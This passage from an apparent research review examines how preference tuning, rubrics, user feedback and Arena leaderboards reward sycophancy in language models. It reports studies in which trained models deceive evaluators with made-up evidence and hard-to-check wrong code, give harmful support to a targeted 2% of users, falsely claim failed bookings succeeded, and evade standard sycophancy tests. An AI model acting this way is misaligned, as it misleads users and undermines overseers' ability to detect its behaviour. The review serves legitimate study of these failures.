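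After 1,000 steps, the models trained with emphasized rubrics agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time on average, compared with 36.93% for those trained with suppressed rubrics, a gap of 2.95 percentage points. The rate with the neutral rubric was 37.89%, so the emphasized rubrics raised it by about two points and the suppressed rubrics lowered it by about one. The gap was largest for supportiveness, at about 6 points.

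All 20 pairs showed a gap in the same direction, which would happen about once in a million tries if the rubrics made no difference. The individual runs are much weaker evidence. When the researchers graded the degree of agreement instead of counting failures, the confidence intervals of 38 of the 40 models overlapped the neutral model's.

This effect is small given how blunt some of the rubrics were. The user compliance rubric penalized any answer that questioned the user's assumptions, yet its gap was under 4 points. Training may have been too short, since the gap was still widening when it stopped, from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.1 at step 250 and 1.7 at step 500. The training prompts may also have contained too few false claims for the model to learn much about endorsing them.

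Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected these values to show the effect. They started with 3,602 values and had Claude Sonnet 4 rate how likely each was to encourage sycophancy. They then ranked values by how often a simulated judge preferred the sycophantic answer in 20 test scenarios, and chose a varied set of 20 from the top 50. When they repeated the training with 20 values drawn at random, emphasizing some values, such as self-expression, increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasizing others, such as clinical precision, reduced it. The experiment shows that a rubric can make a model more agreeable, but not how often developers' rubrics do so.

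This result is easier to act on than the one for Olmo 3, because a developer could find the likely cause by reading a few sentences of the rubric. A rubric that discourages unwanted agreement might also change how well the model solves problems, but the study did not test this, since both of its measures concern agreement.

### Evaluators who approve of wrong answers

Preference tuning relies on raters to tell good answers from bad ones. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested it on hard tasks with raters who had little time. The models had 7 billion parameters and are now several generations old. Later work has cast doubt on part of the result.

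The first task used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model picked one of two answers and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and they could consult the passage. The second task used APPS, a set of hard programming problems. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether the model's program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases.

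For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about such questions and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two easiest of the benchmark's tests, because evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests. Reinforcement learning raised approval with all three rewards, but correctness barely improved.

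| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the model was trained on the first reward, the evaluators did worse than chance. They tried at least as hard as before. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes both before and after training. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the tuned model's answers and wrote slightly more tests.

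The tuned model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and included more convincing made-up evidence, such as statistics. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One program that passed all of the evaluators' tests passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The untuned model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but was easier to recognize as wrong. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, correctness improved, and the remaining wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

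The experiment suggests that a higher approval rating is weak evidence of a more capable model, at least on tasks that raters can't easily check. It did not measure deference, because no user states an opinion in the tasks it used.

### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) set out to build on this work but disputed it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the training code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the passage. When they reran the original code, the model learned to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

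A reward model that isn't given the passage has little basis for scoring a correct answer above a plausible wrong one. Correctness and reward are then almost uncorrelated across the language model's answers, so by the covariance identity, optimizing the reward does little to improve correctness, though it can still make the arguments more persuasive.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the reward based on Arena votes. They switched to Llama 3.1, gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. The missing text therefore seems to be the main reason accuracy did not improve.

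Wen and colleagues defended their design in a response published with the critique. They say that cutting inputs short is common in training software, and that many companies may lack the computing power for long ones. They left the passage out of the reward model's input to imitate raters who have no time to check a long source. Some real labelling may well happen this way, but the original paper presented its method as standard practice and, according to Chandna and colleagues, mentioned neither restriction.

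In their replication, Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, test the other reward model for the reading task or retrain the programming model. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. That result has therefore held up better, but its reward came from unit tests rather than anyone's preferences, so the training resembles RLVR with too few tests more than preference tuning.

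*Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly reports that approval rose while honesty fell. After RLHF, more than 80% of the model's answers received the top rating from evaluators, which the paper reports as a 48% increase. In a marketplace test, the model made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and statements that were true but misleading. These results measure misleading language, so they don't show whether the model became less able to find the right answer.

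### Simulated users and the tests that missed the change

Chandna and colleagues think training on approval carries a greater risk of teaching a model to mislead people when the approval comes from users rather than paid raters. A model usually knows nothing about the rater who will score its answer, so it can only learn what works on raters in general. But users reveal a lot about themselves in what they write, so a model can learn to treat them differently from one another.

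In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, most of them played by another copy of the same model. They used KTO, which needs only a good or bad label for each answer rather than a pair of answers to compare.

Some of the simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it highly for supporting them. Others asked political questions, wanted advice on a risky decision or tried to book a ticket through a tool that returned an error. The starting model was seldom harmful, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging drug use, agreeing with extreme political views and telling users that failed bookings had gone through. Models from Google's Gemma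 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

In a second version of the therapy experiment, only 2% of users rewarded harmful support. The model learned to recognize these users from their background descriptions and gave harmful support only to them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. At first the descriptions implied that these users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, but the researchers got the same result without this hint. When they let the model reason privately before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

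Standard sycophancy tests often failed to detect this behavior. Williams and colleagues ran the trained models on two tests from Anthropic's 2023 paper on sycophancy and on one test of toxic language. The scores often did not change even when every simulated user had rewarded bad behavior. When only 2% of the therapy users had done so, the scores were the same as the starting model's. This is unsurprising. A model that misbehaves with one user in 50 can change an average over all users by at most two points, and the test questions contain none of the cues that distinguish those users.

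Attempts to prevent the harm sometimes made it harder to notice. The researchers mixed ordinary safety data into each round of training, in some runs as much as 75% of the examples. In the therapy conversations, this barely reduced the harmful behavior but improved scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Using GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations before training often worked better. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking.

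Because the users were simulated, the experiment can't show how often real people would reward such answers. The researchers call the feedback in the risky-decision task unrealistic. But the 2% result means that the training could still go wrong for a few users even if most gave sensible ratings.

Developers are more likely to notice harmful behavior if they check answers to prompts like those used in training. A model judge could separate harmful from harmless answers in the therapy and political conversations, but it often missed subtler behavior in the booking and advice tasks. Outside evaluators usually can't run this check because they don't have the training prompts.

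## What raters, users and preference datasets reward

Some of the simulated users in those experiments rewarded harmful support because the researchers had designed them to. Real people also tend to prefer accommodating answers, but only slightly in most recorded comparisons, and part of that preference is for answers that agree with users who are right.

### Anthropic's 2023 study

The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's 2023 study of 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a regression to predict the workers' choices:

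$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i}}$$

Here φᵢ is +1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal, and αᵢ is the feature's weight. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference in reward calculated from named features. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model (another name for a reward model) trained on the same data.

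Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer was chosen, although an authoritative tone was a stronger predictor in some versions of the analysis. The effects were small, with no single feature changing an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen. The belief-matching feature is also broader than sycophancy. GPT-4 judged which answer agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", so both a meatless recipe for a vegetarian and an endorsement of a conspiracy theory the user believes would count as matches.

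To test false beliefs directly, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions and compared answers that agreed with the user to answers that corrected the user. To make the agreeing answers strong, they sampled 4,096 of them and used a preference model to pick the most convincing. The preference model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's assistant at the time, scored the agreeing answer higher 95% of the time when the correction was a bare denial. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the correction usually scored higher, so much of the 95% was probably a preference for a full answer over a curt one. But on the misconceptions that Claude 2 found most plausible, the agreeing answer still scored higher than the explained correction 45% of the time.

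Crowdworkers compared the same agreeing answers with the explained corrections, with five workers judging each pair. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They had no internet access, and they were not the people who held the false belief. If the author-coupling conjecture is right, people who held the belief would choose the agreeing answer more often.

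### Mixed effects of optimization

Anthropic also measured how three kinds of sycophancy changed during optimization: praising an argument more because the user likes it, changing a factual answer to fit the user's tentative guess, and repeating a user's wrong attribution of a poem. Best-of-N sampling from an earlier Claude model, using the Claude 2 preference model, reduced the effect of wrong guesses and wrong attributions. Over the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model came to repeat more wrong attributions and to follow users' opinions more closely in its feedback. When reinforcement learning used a different preference model, users' opinions came to affect feedback more and their guesses came to affect answers more, but there was no clear trend for the poems.

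The covariance identity is consistent with such differences, since the best-of-N test and the training run used different starting models and prompts. The researchers also note that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training stages had probably contributed.

A fall in sycophancy doesn't show that a preference model is good at discouraging it. In another test, a model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 answers to each misconception, and the Claude 2 preference model picked the one it ranked highest. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of its picks were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred truthful answers. For roughly half of these misconceptions, then, a truthful answer was available but the preference model ranked a sycophantic one above it.

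The researchers improved the preference model's choices without retraining it by starting each conversation with an exchange in which the user asked for a truthful answer and the assistant agreed to give one. Best-of-N sampling then consistently produced less sycophantic answers than it did with the original preference model.

### Three datasets and the validity of the user's claim

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also assessed whether the user's claim deserved agreement, a judgement missing from the 2023 regression. They sampled HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment and kept the 41,783 cases in which the user made at least one claim. A Gemini model then rated each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In one of their examples for the grader, a tenant plans to attack a landlord's ratings from several accounts after the landlord ignored black mold.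 A sycophantic answer sympathizes and goes along with the plan, while a good answer sympathizes but distinguishes an honest review from fake ones.

The *margin* is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer is more agreeable than the other, minus the share in which it is less agreeable. The last column of the table is calculated from the others and excludes ties.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin (points) | How often the more agreeable answer wins, without ties |
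|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

Ties were the most common outcome in every dataset. Without them, HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena look alike, and Community Alignment is close to even.

Two other grading models gave margins in the same direction for all three datasets. But any two graders agreed on only 54–61% of individual pairs about which answer was more agreeable or whether the answers tied. Random grading errors would pull the margins towards zero, so the real preference could be somewhat larger. But the margins don't separate agreement from other qualities, which the 2023 regression tried to do. The two answers in a Chatbot Arena vote usually come from different models, and the more agreeable model may also be better informed or write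 more clearly.

The margins vary a good deal with the kind of claim:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |

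All three datasets favor agreement with users who are right, as a developer would want. They differ on invalid moral claims, where the preference for agreement nearly disappears in HH-RLHF (−2.3) but is larger in Chatbot Arena (+23.4) than for any other kind of claim in the table. The researchers reported any group with more than 100 comparisons, and at that size chance could shift a margin by about 14 points either way. The Chatbot Arena result is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the true HH-RLHF margin could easily be zero.

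Bhattacharjee and colleagues also counted two outright failures, agreeing inappropriately and strongly challenging a valid claim. Preferred answers were slightly more likely than the alternatives to agree inappropriately, by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. They were less likely to strongly challenge a valid claim, by 2.5, 4.1 and 0.7 points respectively.

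These two preferences reward agreement when a model can't determine who is right. In Chatbot Arena, when only one of the two answers agreed inappropriately, it won 55% of the time. When only one wrongly challenged the user, it won 26%. In Community Alignment, the corresponding figures are 50% and 39%. So even where raters don't favor sycophancy, an answer loses more often when it contradicts a user who is right than when it agrees with one who is wrong. A model trained on these choices could become less likely to disagree, even if no rater wanted flattery.

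### How the annotation task may affect the result

The three datasets collected preferences in different ways and from different groups of people. HH-RLHF workers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena's voters were real users on an open site. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that Community Alignment's annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, went through training and attention checks, and explained their choices in 44% of comparisons. HH-RLHF has about 169,000 comparisons from only 115 annotators, so its margin may partly reflect the tastes of a small group. Community Alignment has 3,603 annotators in five countries.

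Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a Chatbot Arena voter may pick the answer they personally like, while a Community Alignment annotator may think more about the values an answer expresses. Having to give a reason might also make people more careful about choosing an answer that merely flatters.

The answers may matter as much as the instructions. For the first turn of each Community Alignment conversation, one model was asked for responses that "represent diverse values" and wrote three answers together. The fourth was an ordinary answer from a Llama model. Answers produced this way may differ mainly in the values they appeal to and less in whether they correct the user, which would help explain why 70% of the comparisons were ties.

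The mix of topics can't fully explain the contrast on invalid moral claims, because that comparison already holds the broad type of claim fixed. But nobody has had people rate the same answers under the different sets of instructions, so the explanation based on the task remains a guess. There are also exceptions within Community Alignment, so careful annotators can evidently still favor agreeable answers. Among its American annotators, the margin was +10.1 for invalid factual claims and −14.2 for contested claims about the user's own character or abilities. Each figure rests on only a few hundred comparisons, and on far fewer separate choices, because every four-way choice produces three comparisons.

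Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited the labels but trained no model on them, so the margins measure what people chose, not how much tuning on those choices would change a model.

### Validation and indirect advice

Answers can also accommodate a user without endorsing a claim, for example by comforting the user or avoiding a clear recommendation. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for this in preference data, using measures that Yang and colleagues later applied to training checkpoints. They compared preferred and rejected answers for 1,445 requests for advice from LMSys, UltraFeedback and PRISM, and in 10,000 random pairs from HH-RLHF.

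| Behavior | Advice: preferred | Advice: rejected | HH-RLHF: preferred | HH-RLHF: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings or perspective | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Avoids direct guidance | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

The differences in validation and indirectness are statistically significant but small, and there is no significant difference in accepting the user's framing. The comparison doesn't show whether comfort was appropriate in each case. Someone who asks how to make friends after having a baby, for example, may reasonably want reassurance.

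In the same paper, Cheng and colleagues showed that preference labels can change these habits a great deal when they point consistently in one direction. They used DPO to train Llama 3 8B on pairs in which the chosen answer matched people's replies to a post in whether it validated the writer. Before training, the model's rate of validating writers whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong was 58 points above that of human commenters. After training, it was 3 points below on held-out posts. On general advice, the rate went from 59 points above the human rate to 12 points below, so the training overshot.

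The same method hardly changed how often the model accepted a user's framing. So a developer can train away the comforting language and still have a model that bases its advice on the user's mistaken account of events.

### When the advice concerns the rater's own conduct

The raters in preference datasets often have little at stake. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked people to evaluate advice about conflicts they were part of. In two experiments, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized that person's actions. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The sycophantic version of the chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading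 commercial systems did.

The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were, on seven-point scales, when the reply or chatbot was sycophantic.

| Rating | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
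| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Wish to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Sycophantic advice raised participants' ratings of its quality by about 9–15% and their belief that they were in the right by 25–62%. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those given critical advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given sycophantic advice. A developer who measured helpfulness by these users' ratings would have recorded the sycophantic advice as an improvement.

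Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair", which suggests that they didn't notice the bias they were rewarding. Their judgement of the conflict didn't differ significantly when the reply had a warmer, more human style or when they were told it came from a person, even though they trusted the supposed human more.

The experiments probably exaggerate how much people would prefer endorsement in an ordinary comparison, because they compared it with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition because they found that people often read neutral replies as approval. Each participant also saw only one kind of advice, whereas a rater who sees two answers side by side may notice what the flattering one leaves out. In the live chats, nobody established whether the participant was in the wrong, so some of the agreement may have been deserved. The participants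 were from the United States, and the outcomes are mostly intentions they stated after a single conversation.

The results don't clearly support the author-coupling conjecture either. If people especially liked agreement when defending their own views, they might have preferred it most in real conflicts, but the preference was weaker there than in imagined ones. The formats differed too much for this to count firmly against the conjecture. The closest match in the preference data is probably the +23.4 margin for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where people also judge answers to their own messages.

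### What optimization can do with a small margin

A slight preference in the data can have a large effect on a model. Suppose a reward model learned exactly the preference implied by each dataset's counts of inappropriate agreement, and that this preference was the same for every prompt. In HH-RLHF, when only one of the two answers agreed inappropriately, that answer won 58% of the time, which is a reward gap of 0.32 under Bradley-Terry. The table applies the odds formula from the theory to a model that starts out agreeing inappropriately 30% of the time.

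| Dataset | Wins for inappropriate agreement | Reward gap | After tuning at strength 1 | Strength 5 | Strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 58% | 0.32 | 37% | 68% | 91% |
| Chatbot Arena | 55% | 0.21 | 35% | 56% | 78% |
| Community Alignment | 50% | 0.02 | 30% | 32% | 33% |

A strength of 10 corresponds to a penalty weight of 0.1, a common setting for DPO. The formula's results show why a two-point gap between preferred and rejected answers isn't reassuring in itself. They aren't forecasts, because the formula assumes ideal training and an overall win rate can misstate the reward tilt.

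Other qualities also affect the reward and can outweigh the preference for agreement. The workers who chose between answers for HH-RLHF somewhat favored those that matched the user's beliefs. Yet best-of-N sampling with a preference model trained partly on their choices made Anthropic's model less likely to follow a user's wrong guess. If the best-written answers to a prompt usually correct the user, selecting for quality will favor corrections.

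We also can't infer much about particular users from an average. In Chatbot Arena, the margin was −3.5 points for invalid claims when the user seemed open to criticism, but +23.4 points for invalid moral claims overall. A model that can distinguish these situations could become more honest with people who ask for criticism and more sycophantic with people who want support for a bad decision. The therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained learned an extreme version of this behavior.

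Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking preference data by the validity of the user's claim and reweighting it before training, so that agreement isn't rewarded where correction is needed. This should help with preferences visible in the labels, but it would probably not have prevented the rise in accommodation in Olmo 3, where the chosen answers already favored correcting false beliefs.

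## Arena leaderboards and the judges that imitate them

Chatbot Arena ranks models using the same votes that slightly favored agreeable answers. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the site, presents these votes as reflecting how people use models in the real world. A high rank now brings a developer a lot of publicity. The site later became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena. How far a model could rise by agreeing with mistaken users depends on how the ranking works and what Arena corrects for.

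### From votes to a ranking

Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, with one score for each model instead of one for each answer. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the calculation as a logistic regression. For vote i, the list Xᵢ has one entry per model: +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all the others. Yᵢ is 1 if the left model won and 0 if it lost. The scores β are the ones that best predict the votes:

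$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_{\beta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(\sigma(X_i^\top \beta),\ Y_i\big)$$

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the predicted probability of the actual result falls. Multiplying Xᵢ by β gives the left model's score minus the right model's, and σ converts that difference into the left model's chance of winning. Because all the scores are fitted together, beating a strong opponent counts for more than beating a weak one.

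Arena reports the scores on a scale like that of chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A win rate of p therefore corresponds to a lead of

$$400 \log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

points. A model that wins 55% of its votes against another is about 35 points ahead of it.

Arena voters are not a cross-section of the public. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 votes from April to July 2025 and found that about 30% of the prompts concerned software or AI. Model rankings also changed with the type of prompt. More than a thousand prompts were bare greetings such as "hi there", and voters still picked a winner in 79% of these cases. Some of these choices were probably arbitrary, but replies to a greeting can differ in little except style.

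### Controlling for style and tone

In August 2024 many people wondered why the small GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. Li and colleagues suspected length and formatting, and added them to the regression. Zᵢ records how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists, and γ holds the weight of each feature:

$$\hat\beta, \hat\gamma = \arg\min_{\beta,\gamma}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(\sigma(X_i^\top \beta + Z_i^\top \gamma),\ Y_i\big)$$

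They divide the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers. A 20-token gap therefore counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

The regression can separate a model from its style because the same model writes longer answers than its opponents on some prompts and shorter ones on others. If voters favor the longer answer whoever wrote it, the regression attributes that preference to length. Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, a lead of about 0.4 in log-odds, and the usual extra length of A's answers also adds 0.4. The regression then gives the two models about the same score. In the actual data, length mattered much more than the formatting features.

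Scale AI, a data-labelling company, applies similar controls on a rival leaderboard. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that occasionally asks users to compare their current model's answer with another model's. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the alternative won only 20% of the time, while those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. The company also controls for loading time, because users favored slower answers.

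In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended Arena's controls to test whether the increasingly expressive tone of new models was winning votes. A Gemini model labelled the tone of each conversation's answers on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, and LMArena added terms for tone and the number of emojis to its regression. The table shows the main changes in rank from all these controls.

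| Controls | Models that rose | Models that fell |
|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting (Li and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus, Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o mini, Grok-2 mini |
| Length, formatting, emojis and tone (Arena) | Claude 3.7 | Grok-3, experimental Llama 4 Maverick |
| Length only (Scale AI) | GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 (both 5th to 3rd) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (1st to 4th), Gemini 2.5 Flash (5th to 10th) |
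| Loading time only (Scale AI) | GPT-5 Chat (2nd to 1st), Gemini 2.5 Flash (5th to 3rd) | Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking (2nd to 7th) |

According to Arena, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. On the Elo scale, where the rating gap is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds of winning, these win rates correspond to gaps of about 100 and 220 points.

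The 64% is a raw win rate for answers sorted by tone, so it doesn't show that a developer could gain 100 points by making a neutral model cheerful. The comparison doesn't hold the models fixed, and if stronger models write more warmly, some of their strength would be counted as an effect of tone. The prompt matters too. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, but Arena attributes this to users who ask the model to roast them, so it isn't evidence that voters generally enjoy hostility. A neutral or negative tone may also be more common when a model refuses a request or fails at it.

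The regression controls for the models, but its weights still come from observational data. Measuring the causal effect would require an experiment, such as rewriting the same answer in two tones and randomly assigning which version voters see. Li and colleagues said in 2024 that they hoped to run randomized trials for length and formatting.

### Why agreement survives these controls

Whether an answer gives way to a mistaken user is a matter of content, separate from its length, formatting and tone. An answer can reject a false claim in a cheerful tone with three emojis, or accept it in one dry sentence. If voters favor answers that give way and the regression has no term for this, their preference raises the model's score.

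Style controls could remove some of this credit by accident. Agreeing answers may tend to be warmer, and the regression would then attribute part of their advantage to tone. The classifier's instructions define a positive tone as friendly and supportive, which is close to some kinds of accommodation. Length control could easily have the opposite effect. A correction usually needs an explanation, so an answer that simply agrees may be shorter. If the shorter answer wins anyway, the regression adjusts for its length disadvantage and gives the model a higher score than it would have had without the control. The method doesn't determine which effect is larger.

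The controls can also take away credit that a model deserves, so adding more of them doesn't necessarily bring a ranking closer to capability. Li and colleagues give the example of an answer that reasons step by step, which makes it longer and often better. The regression can't separate the effects of length and reasoning on votes. Controlling for loading time creates the same problem on Scale AI's leaderboard. Extended thinking helped Claude models on harder prompts but also made them slower, and controlling for loading time alone lowered the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 by five places.

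A rough calculation suggests that agreeing with mistaken users adds few points to a model's Arena score. In the Chatbot Arena votes that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied, an answer that agreed inappropriately won 55% of the time against one that did not. Suppose that a tenth of all votes involve a user who is wrong, and that one model always agrees with such users while its otherwise equal rivals never do. Its overall win rate would be 50.5%, a lead of about 3.5 points. If half of all votes involved a mistaken user, the lead would be about 17 points. For comparison, Arena treats models within 5 points of each other as statistically indistinguishable in live voting.

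Wrongly challenging a user would lose a model more points. When only one answer strongly challenged a valid claim, that answer won 26% of the time, so a model that did this in a tenth of its votes would lose about 17 points. The one-tenth share is an assumption, and the calculation treats every prompt alike. Still, if these numbers are even roughly right, a developer could raise a model's rank much more through length and tone than through sycophancy. But training on the votes with strong optimization can turn even a small preference into a large change in behavior.

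### What Arena measures in late 2026

Arena doesn't correct its scores for how much a model agrees with users. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), which covers changes in method since July 2025, lists no control for agreement or sycophancy as of 26 October 2026. It also doesn't list sentiment control, which Arena had said in 2025 it would soon add to every category. Style control appears to be the default on the text leaderboard. In August 2025 Arena announced that the search leaderboard would use the ordinary formula, without style control, while it studied how style works there. This implies that other leaderboards were already using style control, and the changelog doesn't record a reversal.

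Arena added two more terms to its default formula in May 2026, when it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it interrupts with a comparison. The terms correct for voters' tendency in these chats to favor the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. An agreement term would fit into the regression just as easily, but it is hard to establish when the user is wrong, as it is for an agreement penalty in training.

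The closest thing to such a measure is *factuality*, which Arena introduced in July 2026. Arena extracts checkable claims from a sample of answers, uses search agents to estimate the probability that each claim is true, and compares the two answers' average probabilities. It then fits one set of scores to the human votes and the factuality results, with a 25% weight on factuality. By launch, Arena had labelled more than 2 million claims, and about 87% of those on the text leaderboard were labelled true.

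Scores for factuality and human preference were only weakly correlated. When factuality is given more weight, OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models gain or stay level, while Claude and Gemini models stay level or fall. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 fall the most. Preference scores have climbed over time at nearly every company, but only OpenAI's flagship models have also steadily become more factual. A long answer with many facts can look thorough and win votes while containing more errors than a short one, so these results don't show that the other companies' models are winning votes through sycophancy.

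The factuality measure should detect when a model repeats a user's false factual claim as true, but it misses sycophancy on questions that a search can't settle. It also doesn't reward a model for correcting a user, because Arena records a tie when one answer makes true claims and the other makes no checkable claims. An answer that sympathizes with a misinformed user and avoids the subject therefore does as well on this measure as one that politely explains the mistake, and the human vote decides between them.

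Most readers of the leaderboard won't see even this correction, because it is off by default. Users have to open a menu of corrections and select factuality (Arena, *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*, 2026).

Arena also scores models on multi-step tasks. Its steerability score originally measured whether a model fixed a mistake right after the user pointed it out. In September 2026 Arena changed it to give credit for needing fewer corrections. The score measures progressive change (fixing real mistakes), and no counterpart measures how models respond when users "correct" something that was right. The Alignment Index, added in October, covers unauthorized actions, false attribution and false claims to have completed a task.

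### Llama 4 Maverick

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard, which puzzled people who tried the model, because it didn't seem that good. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a press report from that spring, recounts that the leaderboard version, which Meta had "optimized for conversationality", was slightly different from the public one.

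In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, Arena identified the leaderboard version as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and said Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results, added the released version to the leaderboard and promised to tighten its policies.

When Arena controlled for tone and emojis later that month, the experimental version was one of two models it named as dropping in rank. In September 2025, the released version tied for 12th place among 13 models on Scale AI's leaderboard. That result isn't directly comparable with second place on Arena, because the voters were different and the rivals by then included newer models such as GPT-5.

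The case shows that a developer could tune a model for votes and get nearly to the top of the ranking with a version that its customers could not use. The version's expressive style seems to have been part of its appeal. But Arena's statement and the change in rank don't establish whether the experimental version also gave in to mistaken users more often than the released one.

### Choosing models by their votes

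In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 private Meta models on the main leaderboard in the month before the Llama 4 release. Several companies could test variants this way and publish only the score of the one they released.

Choosing the highest-scoring variant raises the published score partly because the winner has usually been lucky and partly because voters really do like some variants more than others. Singh and colleagues tried both cases with their own models. Two identical copies of a small model scored 1,052 and 1,069, and two different variants of a larger one scored 1,059 and 1,097, but the margins of error overlap within each pair.

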